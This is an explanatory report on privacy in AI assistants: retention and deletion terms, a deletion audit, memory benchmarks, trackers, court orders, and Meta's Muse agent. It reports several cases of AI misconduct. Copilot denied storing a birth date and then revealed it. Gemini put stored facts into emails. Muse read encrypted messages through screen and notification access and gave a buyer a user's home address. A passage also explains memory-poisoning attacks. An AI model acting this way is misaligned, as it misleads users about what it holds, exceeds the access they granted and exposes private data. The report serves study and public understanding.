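Training creates the copies that are hardest to remove. If a user lets Anthropic train on their chats, the company may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not affect training runs already in progress or finished models. Models mostly reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data, so they would rarely reproduce a single mention of Owen's allergy, but Denise could not check that it was gone.

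### What the delete buttons reach

Archiving a ChatGPT conversation does not delete it. When a user deletes a conversation, it disappears from their view at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists exceptions for chats that the company has already de-identified and for data it must keep for security or legal reasons. Files the user saved separately and memories that came from the chat remain until the user deletes them too.

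Disconnecting an account stops the assistant's future access but doesn't delete what it has already used. OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* says that after a user unlinks their email, any emails ChatGPT has already used remain in those conversations. Google says Gemini may go on using a message for days after someone deletes it from Gmail.

After a user turns off "Chat history" in Microsoft's Copilot, Microsoft waits 30 days and then deletes the inferences Copilot has drawn from old chats. If the user turns the setting back on before then, the inferences return. Turning off "Saved memories" only stops Copilot from saving new ones, and Microsoft tells users to press a separate "Delete all memories" button to remove existing ones. In August 2026, Microsoft began moving users to a new version of the app. It is transferring their old Copilot files to OneDrive, its cloud storage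 service, and now directs users to manage them there.

Some controls, such as asking Muse to forget something, can leave the original in place. If a user removes a video from the public feed of Vibes, Meta's app for AI-made clips, Meta keeps it in the user's own media section, where they can repost it.

### The companies' terms compared

Most of the terms below come from the companies' own notices and help pages. Meta's general rule comes from its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. Axios described Apple's terms and Meta's Incognito Chat, which Meta had begun to release by August 2026. The figure for Claude's incognito chats comes from a news report in techyes' *Meta ai incognito chats*.

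| Provider | Ordinary chats | Temporary chats | What can remain after deletion | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Everything for up to 30 days; some data longer for security or legal reasons | Yes, unless the user turns it off |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours | Chats that people have reviewed, for up to three years | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on; never temporary chats |
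| Meta (Meta AI) | Meta decides case by case | Incognito Chat stores nothing | Meta decides case by case | Yes, including stored voice recordings from Quest headsets |
| Anthropic (Claude) | As long as "reasonably necessary"; users can delete them | At least 30 days | Everything for up to 30 days; flagged chats for two years; de-identified training copies for five | Only if the user allows it; never incognito chats |
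| Microsoft (new Copilot app) | No fixed limit; users can delete them | No separate terms | Saved memories and OneDrive files, until the user deletes them | Not for foundation models |
| Apple (Apple Intelligence) | On the device, or in the cloud only while answering | Same as ordinary chats | Nothing in Apple's cloud | No; Apple uses cloud requests only to answer them |

Gemini's terms are better for users who never delete their chats, because it keeps only the last 18 months, while ChatGPT keeps everything indefinitely. Users who delete every chat are better off with ChatGPT. They can expect most of their chats to leave OpenAI's systems within a month, whereas Google may keep a reviewed chat for three years.

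Microsoft's terms changed when it replaced its app. In the older version, Microsoft stored conversations for 18 months by default, trained its models on them unless the user opted out, and offered no way to opt out of human review. In the new app, Microsoft does not train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such products, on prompts, responses or files. The new terms do not include the 18-month limit.

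Apple's row does not cover requests that a user sends on to ChatGPT. Axios noted that Apple's approach limits how much history the company can use for personalization.

### The FORGETMENOT audit

A company's terms describe what it intends to delete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested what five assistants could reveal about a user before and after deletion. The study used free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika, and collected data in June and July 2026.

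The researchers invented two people and gave each 83 attributes, including favourite food, blood type, credit score and criminal record. They chose unusual values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. In the ordinary version of the test, each invented user had about 13 conversations and mentioned the facts while asking for help with everyday tasks, without asking the assistant to remember them. In the pasted-text version, the user pasted in a document or email that contained words such as "remember" and asked the assistant to summarise or rewrite it. With three repeats of each test, the audit came to about 3,800 sessions.

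To find out what each assistant had stored in memory, the team deleted the chats but left the memory in place. They read the memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?" and then asked about each attribute by name. The table shows the share of the 83 attributes they found in the ordinary version. Replika's total is calculated from the study's averages.

| Assistant | Found by any method | Found by asking about each attribute | Visible on the memory page |
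|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Replika | 59.0% | 48.2% | 38.6% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 34.9% | 0% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 30.1% | 0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 25.3% |

On average, specific questions recovered 42% of the attributes and the memory page showed 21%, so users could see about half of what the assistants could tell them. Much of this 21-point gap comes from Gemini and Copilot, which displayed no memories. For the other three assistants, the gap averaged 14 points, ranging from zero for Claude to 31 for ChatGPT.

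The general question that a curious user would probably ask brought up 31.3% of the attributes from ChatGPT and only 6.0% from Claude, so it was a poor substitute for specific questions. A low total also did not mean that an assistant avoided sensitive matters, since Claude stored the fewest attributes but kept all the financial ones. ChatGPT kept all the financial attributes too, and 91% of the health attributes.

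Pasted text made most of the assistants store more. Copilot's total rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, Claude's from 31.3% to 47.0%, Gemini's from 33.7% to 44.6% and ChatGPT's slightly, to 84.3%. Replika's fell to about 47%. Claude kept no identifiers, such as legal names and phone numbers, in the ordinary version, but kept half of them when they appeared in pasted text. The word "remember" in someone's old email apparently had much the same effect as an instruction from the user.

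### What came back after deletion

The team then deleted the saved memories as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. The figures below give the share of answers that revealed the correct fact. They can't be compared with the storage rates above, which count an attribute as stored even if it came up only once. The figures for Replika with its memory kept are again calculated from averages.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, memory kept | Ordinary chats, all deleted | Pasted text, memory kept | Pasted text, all deleted |
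|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

After ordinary chats, deleting the memories made little difference to Copilot's rate of revealing personal details and reduced ChatGPT's by only about a quarter. ChatGPT still revealed details such as ulcerative colitis, an approved H-1B work visa and a break with the user's parents. Details this specific are unlikely to be lucky guesses.

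Gemini's 0% applies only to direct questions after ordinary chats. The researchers also tried indirect requests, such as a task that required the fact or a demand to finish the sentence "my age is" within 60 seconds. Gemini then revealed 2.9% of the facts, so none of the five assistants passed every deletion test.

Indirect requests sometimes retrieved information that direct requests had not. In one test with the memory still in place, Copilot denied having stored the user's birth date, then gave the date when asked indirectly. Users therefore can't rely on an assistant's answer about whether it has forgotten something.

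Jarin and colleagues also tested whether stored facts could reach other people by email. They used only Gemini because the other assistants did not send emails on their own during the experiments. With its full memory available, Gemini put the requested fact into an email in 31.9% of attempts, even though the fact had not come up in that conversation. It leaked 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and emergency surgery after a miscarriage. Identifiers leaked in only about 10% of attempts. The researchers wrote their prompts to draw the facts out, so these rates do not measure how often leaks happen in ordinary use.

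### How far to trust the audit

A fact that comes back after the 48-hour wait shows that an assistant can go on using information after its user has deleted it. It does not show that OpenAI broke its terms, because the company allows itself 30 days to delete a chat permanently. Repeating the test after 31 days would help to distinguish slow deletion from a copy that is never deleted.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding. The audit used only two invented people and no paid accounts. For Copilot, the same deletion steps left 23.8% of answers revealing a fact in one version of the test and 1.9% in the other. Both versions used the same people, so differences in the facts are unlikely to explain the gap. Microsoft may have changed the product between the tests, or one of the deletions may have failed. For Gemini, the option to delete all memories was unavailable,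 so the team could only clear the activity history.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer revealed a fact, and its verdicts matched two people's labels on 99% of a set of 500 answers. The use of a model as judge is therefore a smaller concern than the lack of a control account that had never received the facts. Some attributes, such as gender or diet, are easy to guess, and a control would have shown how many correct answers came from guessing.

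The researchers also had no access to the companies' systems, so they could measure only what an assistant revealed. An assistant that refuses to answer looks the same as one that has stored nothing. With its memory in place, Claude withheld the fact in 87% of indirect requests after ordinary chats, compared with 59% for ChatGPT. Claude's low measured storage rate may therefore partly reflect caution about answering.

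For the same reason, the audit can't show why deleted facts came back. A search index may have been slow to update. The team pressed ChatGPT's button for deleting saved memories around the time OpenAI was moving its users to background summaries. If the button didn't clear those summaries, that would explain why the facts came back, but only OpenAI can confirm this.

### When a court overrides the delete button

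A *legal hold* is a duty to preserve data for a court case, even data a user has deleted. The best-known example involving an assistant comes from the copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, over the use of its articles to train AI models and their appearance in the models' answers. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve the ChatGPT logs it would otherwise delete. The newspaper wanted to search them for copies of its articles, and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might be the most likely to delete their chats.

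OpenAI confirmed that it had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since the middle of that month, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. One user's angry post about this drew more than a million views. The software engineer Simon Willison thought businesses paying for access to OpenAI's models might switch to providers whose retention terms the court order did not override. OpenAI told customers that they could still control whether it trained on their chats.

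OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, and it went back to its usual deletion schedule. It still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. The sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. Nearly all of the people in it had nothing to do with the dispute, and OpenAI objected for that reason, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. His ruling did not decide the copyright claims.

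A legal hold can't recover data that a provider has already erased, so what it preserves depends on the ordinary retention period. If an order arrived today, OpenAI could still have chats that users deleted four weeks ago, while Google would have only the last three days of temporary Gemini chats.

### Police requests and privilege

Police can ask for chats too. Google's notice lists enforceable government requests among its grounds for processing Gemini data. OpenAI's policy for US law enforcement requires a warrant to disclose the content of a user's conversations, but a subpoena can be enough for basic account details. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known US warrant asking OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. The suspect in the child-abuse case had described two of the prompts to an undercover agent.

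Chats can also help people who sue an AI company. The report on techyes describes ChatGPT logs as central to lawsuits over mass shootings in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and at Florida State University.

*Privilege* is a legal rule that keeps certain confidential communications, such as those between a client and a lawyer, out of evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the 2025 preservation order by calling for an "AI privilege", and compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The comparison is partly fair because people tell assistants about their health and legal troubles, but doctors and lawyers have professional duties to the people they advise and do not train commercial products on what they hear. Depending on its terms, an AI privilege could also help OpenAI by keeping logs from people who sue it.

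US courts have so far applied existing rules. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, including the government, and that the defendant's lawyers had not directed him to consult Claude.

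That same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself. He relied on the work-product doctrine, which covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. A person normally loses that protection by showing the material to an opponent, and using ChatGPT does not disclose it to one. Neither ruling binds other courts, but they suggest that an ordinary conversation with an assistant about a legal problem has little protection, while preparation for a lawsuit may have some.

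### The reasons for keeping data

The simplest reason to keep a chat is that the user may want to return to it. This doesn't justify keeping copies after the user has deleted the chat. Providers mainly cite safety, reliability, product improvement and legal duties as reasons for keeping those copies.

Safety is a serious reason to keep chats for a time, because someone who misuses an assistant could otherwise erase the evidence straight away. Others might also need the logs, as the lawsuits over the shootings show. But the companies' terms suggest that long retention of every chat is not essential. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours to protect users and the public and to guard against system failures. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days for safety. Some abuse may take weeks to detect, but neither company explains in its terms why it chose its period. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for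 much longer than other chats, which fits the safety argument better than a long period for every chat would, provided that its automated system flags the right ones.

Product improvement is a weaker reason to keep an identifiable person's data for years, since the benefit goes mostly to the company and to other users. Real conversations reveal failures that artificial tests miss, but an assistant can evidently operate without training on every customer's chats. Anthropic trains only on chats whose users allow it, and Microsoft now runs Copilot without using people's prompts to train foundation models, although it did use them in the older app.

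The law can force a company to keep user data, as the New York Times case showed, but what the company must keep depends on what it had chosen to store.

Google also ties retention to features that people want. When a Gemini user turns off "Keep activity", Google stores future chats for only 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. But turning it off also disconnects Gemini from Gmail and the rest of Google Workspace. An assistant has to read a person's email to answer questions about it, but it does not need to keep the conversation for 18 months or use it to train a model.

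## When personal information reaches people it was not meant for

The harm a stored conversation can do depends on who receives it. An assistant may include facts about its user in an email it writes for them, or a contractor, an advertising company or a thief may obtain those facts. Some stored facts are about people who have never used the assistant.

### The five parts of an information flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory of contextual integrity in a 2004 article and developed it in her book *Privacy in Context* (2009). The theory describes any transfer of personal information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which the sender passes it on, such as "in confidence" or "because a court ordered it". Nissenbaum calls these terms transmission principles. A transfer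 respects privacy when all five parameters fit the norms of the setting, and changing even one can make it a violation.

Suppose Denise tells her assistant in March that she has multiple sclerosis and asks what the treatment involves. The assistant saves the diagnosis. In May she asks it to draft a message to her manager about starting late on three Thursdays, and it writes that she is having treatment for multiple sclerosis.

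| Parameter | March conversation | May email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Denise | The assistant, writing as Denise |
| Recipient | The assistant and its provider | Her manager |
| Subject | Denise | Denise |
| Type of information | A diagnosis | A diagnosis |
| Terms | To learn about the treatment | To explain a late start |

The subject and the type of information are the same in both columns, so a filter that only sorted facts into sensitive and harmless could not allow the March conversation while blocking the May email. A flat ban on telling employers about illness would also fail, because the email would need to mention Denise's condition if she were asking for changes to her job on medical grounds.

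The theory is harder to apply to assistants because norms for them are still forming. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above email and social media posts. Yet nearly half had discussed health topics with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances. The researchers see a disconnect between what people worry about and what they do. But people may tell an assistant such things because they expect them to stay private.

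That expectation could fade as people get used to companies reading their chats, and a theory built on norms might then seem to justify the practice. Nissenbaum answers that a norm must also serve the purpose of its setting. Patients who fear exposure hide symptoms from their doctors, which defeats the purpose of medicine even if exposure is common. People who ask an assistant about their health could hide symptoms too.

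### One memory for every part of a life

People keep the parts of their lives separate mainly by telling different things to different people. Denise's manager doesn't know about her sister's debt, and her sister doesn't know about her work appraisals. The assistant has information about both. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the simplest way in which software passes it on to the model:

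$$p = [\,M_u \parallel q\,]$$

$M_u$ is everything the assistant has stored about user $u$, $q$ is the new message, and the bars mean that the software joins the two texts into a single input, $p$. That input includes the diagnosis, the debt and the appraisals, whatever the question. The diagnosis stays out of the email only if the model leaves it out. Before assistants had memory, opening a new chat was enough to separate a question about an illness from a letter to an employer.

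Researchers have built two main tests of that judgement. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues based one of them, *CIMemories*, on contextual integrity and presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2026. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which reused *CIMemories*, the test gives a model a detailed profile of an invented person and tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. For each task, labels show which facts would be inappropriate to share, such as medical history in a loan application.

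This is close to the problem with Denise's email, but *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that much of the published data came out with empty labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Many of the memories also depend on one another for their meaning.

PersistBench tests whether irrelevant memories affect an answer at all. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote invented memories and questions, and a search program kept varying them, favouring versions that made models fail. People then checked every case for realism. Of the final 500 cases, 200 test whether a model brings in memories from an unrelated part of the user's life. Another 200 test whether it agrees with a belief recorded in the user's memories when it should answer objectively, and 100 test whether it uses a memory that would help. Each case has 4 to 16 memories.

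The team tested 18 models. The table gives failure rates for six of them.

| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Sided with a stored belief | Missed a useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

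These rates do not show how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong, because the search was designed to find hard cases. In the first two columns, a model also failed a case if any one of three replies was bad. If the three replies were independent, a 22% chance of failure in each would be enough to produce a rate of 53%. The newest models in the test are about a year old, and their successors may do better. The rates are still useful for comparing the models, since all of them were tested on the same cases.

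Most of what PersistBench counts as leakage also stays between the assistant and its user. If a reply about a sore knee brings up the user's school years, that is odd, but nobody else learns anything. It becomes a disclosure when the reply is a letter to someone else, or when another person can see the screen. PersistBench did not test agents, which can send what they write.

### Completing the task and holding facts back

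One remedy is to give the model fewer memories, but this can also withhold useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories whose cosine similarity to the question, a measure commonly used to search past chats, exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60% cut the use of irrelevant memories from 50% to zero, but it also raised the failure rate from 20% to 97% in cases where a memory would have helped.

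Similarity is a poor way to choose memories because it measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether one belongs in the other. Denise's diagnosis is closely related to her Thursday appointments but doesn't belong in the email. Owen's milk allergy is relevant to a question about a birthday party even though the question doesn't mention food. Using a second model to choose the memories worked a little better. The use of irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 31%, while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%.

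*Privacy Collapse* found that fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, can make a model worse at judging what to keep private, even when the examples are harmless. A model fine-tuned to be helpful may include stored details that are irrelevant to the task, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that trains its assistant to make good use of memory could therefore unintentionally make it more likely to reveal private information.

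Some of this conflict comes from the limits of particular models. Claude Opus 4.5 missed only 2% of useful memories and still used irrelevant ones less often than most models. Across all 18 models, how often a model missed useful memories was only weakly related to how often it used irrelevant ones.

A better model would not remove the conflict entirely, because a private fact sometimes helps the user get what they want. Denise's manager might agree more readily after reading about the illness. Denise should decide whether that is worth the loss of privacy, and the assistant cannot determine the answer from her memory store.

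If the assistant shows the user a draft, she can decide whether to share the personal information in it. An agent that sends email by itself doesn't give her that chance, and in the FORGETMENOT audit Gemini put stored facts into emails in almost a third of attempts. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking the audience before a memory reaches the model. That would help if someone had already recorded which audience each memory was for, but few users would do this by hand.

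### Friends, relatives and strangers

A *non-user* is a person who has no account or agreement with an assistant's provider but is described in someone else's assistant. Carol, the sister who owes Denise $600, is one. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, raised privacy concerns about the friends, relatives and contacts of people who use Muse, which keeps a page on each contact.

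In Nissenbaum's terms, the sender and the subject are now different people. Carol told Denise about her money troubles as a sister, and Denise passed them to a company to get help wording a message. Carol may not know that the page exists, and she can't read, correct or delete it because it is in Denise's account. If a court orders the provider to hand over Denise's chats, they will include what Denise wrote about Carol's debt.

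A wearable microphone gives the other person even less control. Carol chose to tell Denise, but someone talking at the next table did not choose to be heard by anyone in Denise's household, and may not notice a wristband or know whether it is recording. The device also keeps their exact words, and a transcript, even a faulty one, is much harder to dispute than a friend's recollection.

Defenders of assistants can reply that people have always told others about their friends. They are largely right about conversation. Nobody thinks Denise needs Carol's permission before asking a friend how to bring up the debt, and an assistant that refused to discuss absent people would be useless for most questions about family or work. Email companies have also stored messages from non-users for decades.

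But a friend who hears about the debt may know Carol and have reasons to be discreet, while an assistant's provider keeps the text and owes her no loyalty. The provider may also serve many people who know her. Denise's account might mention Carol's debt, a colleague's her warning at work, and a cousin's her miscarriage. Together these would form a profile of Carol, who never signed up. There is no public evidence that Meta or OpenAI combines what different users say about the same person, but the material to do so exists.

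The comparison with gossip therefore supports using what Denise says about Carol to answer Denise's question, but it is a much weaker argument for keeping a page about Carol after the message is gone.

### Contractors who read chats

People who work for the provider, or for a firm it hires, can also see personal information. Google tells Gemini users that human reviewers read some chats. The news site 404 Media made OpenAI's reviewers widely known by investigating Project Lily, in which contractors read real users' ChatGPT prompts. 404 Media then bought ads inside ChatGPT that read "ChatGPT isn't private. OpenAI hires humans to read users' chats," as Cox (2026) describes in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*.

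There is a good case for some human review, since automated checks miss failures that a person would spot. Contractors also usually have no connection to the user or interest in them. The risk is greatest when the text identifies someone the contractor knows, or when a contractor copies it. The larger objection is that users may misunderstand the terms. Cox points out that they may assume their prompts are private, and someone who thinks only software will read a message may write things they would never show a stranger.

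### Trackers on chatbot sites

A tracker is code from another company, placed in a website or app, that reports what visitors do. Researchers at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Spain, looked for trackers in nine assistants: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Mistral's Le Chat. In May 2026, they recorded the traffic while asking about a medical condition, varying the account type and cookie choice. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports the results.

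All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps also passed on the conversation's web address, its automatically generated title, the prompt or a screenshot. If Denise's March chat is called "Living with multiple sclerosis", the title alone could suggest to a company that she has the disease.

This information often came with an identifier that stays the same over time, such as a hashed email address. The hash is a random-looking string of characters computed from the address. The same address always produces the same string, so a company that already has Denise's address can compute the hash and recognise her.

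Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active. On Grok, xAI's assistant, pages that users had chosen to share sent a screenshot to TikTok.

The finding about all nine services is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers counted advertising and analytics addresses owned by Google, Microsoft or Meta as third parties even when the assistant belonged to the same company, and because some of the outside services, such as Sentry, mainly help developers trace software errors. The finding about titles, prompts and screenshots is much more serious, because an error report rarely needs to reveal what a person asked about their health. The researchers couldn't tell from traffic records what the recipients did with the data. Spain's data protection authority has asked for a review at EU level.

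### Attacks, faults and public links

Attackers can try to make an assistant reveal what it has stored, or to plant something false in its memory. Both are possible because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as one stretch of text, and it can't reliably tell its user's requests from those a stranger has written into a web page or an email. Researchers have studied both kinds of attack, and *Authorization Before Context* cites work on planted memories that lie unused until a later conversation.

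A planted memory can do harm long after the user has closed the page it came from, because the software adds it to later chats as though the user had supplied it. A false note that Denise trusts a certain shop could affect months of purchases. Other people's words can get into memory even without an attack, as happened with the pasted emails in the FORGETMENOT audit.

An assistant's memory also makes a stolen password more damaging, because the assistant may already have written a summary of its user's life. A thief who gets into an email account has to read through the messages to learn about their owner.

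The confirmed exposures had simpler causes. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug showed users titles from other people's chat histories, according to The Decoder. ChatGPT had no memory feature then, but a similar bug today could put one person's stored details into another person's answers.

In the summer of 2025, a researcher collected almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that anyone could find through Google. OpenAI did not dispute the figure, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that users had to choose a chat to share and then tick a box to let search engines find it. OpenAI called the feature a short-lived experiment and removed it. According to Slashdot's post of the same title, the chats included alleged non-disclosure agreements, confidential contracts and questions about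 relationships.

Contextual integrity explains why many people saw a privacy failure even though no system was breached and users had technically agreed. Someone who creates a link usually means to send it to a friend or colleague, but ticking the box opened it to the whole public, without the consent of the people named in those contracts and quarrels.

### Reports that Muse read private messages

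The complaints about Meta's Muse come from separate reports, and some have better support than others. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., made the best-known early complaint in September 2026. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* quotes his account. Aten had been discussing new iPhones with his podcast co-host when Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column. Muse also flagged a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. Aten wrote that he had never given Muse permission to read his messages and remembered refusing it.

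Meta denied it. According to a Ukrainian report on the dispute (Syzov, 2026), Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the Mac app can read Apple's Messages only if the user has switched on both Full Disk Access, a Mac setting, and Muse's own Messages connector. Reece (2026), a software developer, then tested part of this claim. In *Muse privacy and trust*, he describes adding code to his own Mac app to open the file where Messages stores conversations. Without Full Disk Access, the Mac blocked the attempt. Opening the file through another program triggered a warning, which Reece thought Aten would have noticed.

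Reece's test makes it unlikely that Muse secretly opened that file, but Muse could read a message in other ways. Paul (2026) found two in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, a Reuters investigation published on November 18. A Meta employee had complained internally that Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she did not recall giving it access to other apps. Reuters asked staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, to help reproduce what she had seen.

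*An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that requests for Muse to read Signal messages worked on an Android phone and a Mac but failed on an iPhone. On the Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. On the Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. Both methods bypassed Meta's connectors, the switches that users would expect to control access.

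Software that can see the screen can read any message shown on it, so Stone's two settings may not have been the only way Muse could read Aten's messages. It is not publicly known whether Aten had allowed Muse to see his screen. Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over how agents use their data.

Meta told Reuters that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant, and called the examples "isolated incidents". Meta added that Android users must opt in to notification access and that a Mac asks for confirmation more than once, according to Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*. However, one employee had found notification access switched on by default. The discrepancy may be because Meta's staff test versions of Muse that differ from the public one.

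The evidence shows that a permission given during set-up can give an agent access to much more information than a user would guess. Someone who lets an agent see notifications may not realise that these include the text of encrypted messages. The sister had chosen a private messaging app, but her words still reached Meta's agent through a setting on someone else's phone. The evidence does not show that Muse broke through the phone's or the computer's own protections.

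Other complaints suggested that Muse was mixing up its users. One employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it gave him balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the balances were someone else's. Others received messages about product orders they had not placed or a childcare request they had not made.

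A member of the Muse team explained internally that built-in prompts push the agent to start conversations between sessions, and that it seemed to be making things up in response, often about money or security. Meta told Reuters that many of the apparent mix-ups were inventions of this kind and that it had dealt with them. Ma describes the messages as confirmed hallucinations, but Reuters could not establish whether the data were invented or real. Hallucination is a plausible explanation, since language models readily produce exact-looking figures. Comparing the two balances with customers' actual accounts would show whether they were real, but nobody has published such a comparison.

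Matt Robb asked Muse to handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. According to his screenshots, Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a collection, and Robb learned of it only after the buyer had come and waited outside. Sood (2026) notes in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the screenshots don't show whether Robb had authorised this earlier. David Singleton of Meta replied that he was looking into it, and that in similar reports Muse had followed instructions and asked for permission correctly.

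The Reuters posts, which people have also cited as evidence that Muse failed privacy tests before its release, date from after the September launch. The pre-launch problem was a VM escape vulnerability, reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). A VM escape lets a program get out of the virtual machine meant to contain it, and this one could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. Meta fixed the flaw just before the launch, so it is evidence of a near miss, not a breach. In October, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) made the more direct accusation that Muse was exposing sensitive chat logs to the public, and that people could find them without hacking skills.

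## How advertising from an assistant's profile differs from other targeted advertising

An advertiser can benefit from a profile without receiving it, because the company that holds the profile sells the chance to reach the people most likely to respond. Search engines and social networks have sold ads this way for many years, so this part of an assistant's advertising is not new.

### Five ways to choose an ad

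*Search advertising* means choosing an ad from the words a person has just typed into a search box. *Contextual advertising* means choosing one from the current page or conversation, without using the person's history. *Behavioural advertising* uses records of what a person has done over time, often across sites and apps. A *custom audience* is a list of people that an advertiser uploads to include them in an ad's audience or exclude them from it, matching them by email address, phone number or device identifier. *Profile-based advertising* means choosing or wording an ad from what an assistant has stored or inferred about a person.

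| Type | Signal | Time span | Share of inference | Who holds the data | What the person or an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The words typed | One query | Low | The search company | Anyone can type the same words and compare the ads |
| Contextual | The page or current chat | One page or chat | Low | The site or app and its ad seller | Anyone can reload a public page, but not a private chat |
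| Behavioural | Visits, clicks and purchases | Weeks to years | High | Ad networks and platforms | The person may see a list of interests; outsiders can run test accounts |
| Custom audience | A match with a list | As old as the list | Low, unless the platform adds similar people | The advertiser has the list; the platform makes the match | The person may see an explanation; outsiders rarely see the list |
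| Profile-based | Memories, chats, connected accounts and conclusions from them | Months to years | High | The assistant's provider | The person may see part of the profile; outsiders need test accounts with a long history |

Older definitions of contextual and behavioural advertising fit assistants badly. According to CDT's *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur*, the US Federal Trade Commission in 2009 defined contextual advertising as ads based on "a single web page or a single search query", with no data kept about the person. A chat can run for months, and an ad chosen from all of it could draw on as much personal detail as a profile contains. The advertising industry's rules, IAB's *Self-Regulatory Principles for Online Behavioral Advertising* (2009), cover data collected across unaffiliated websites and exempt what a site collects only for its own use. Under that wording, a provider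 could choose ads using years of its own users' chats without this counting as "behavioural" advertising.

Companies also combine types of targeting. According to Google's *Ad Rank*, the ranking of search ads depends on the search terms and on the person's location, device and "other user signals and attributes". On Facebook, an advertiser can upload a list of people and narrow it by personal traits, or ask for a "lookalike" audience of similar people.

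Outsiders can measure profiling by comparing accounts. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used six invented TikTok users from different age groups and with different interests, who saw 7,095 videos in ten days. For each account, it compared the share of ads that matched the account's interest with the share of ads on that topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. The difference estimates how much the interest changed the ads. A similar test of an assistant could give two accounts different histories and send the same message from both.

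### One man and five ads

Ray is a hypothetical delivery driver in Kansas City who separated from his wife in October. He rents a small apartment, sees his seven-year-old daughter on weekends, and usually runs out of money a few days before payday.

When Ray types "cheap one bedroom apartment" into a search engine, the search company has those four words and his rough location. It shows him an ad for a listings site. A week later he reads an article about splitting bills after a separation, and a contextual advertising system places a family lawyer's ad beside it. The ad suits Ray, but a student reading the article for an essay would see it too.

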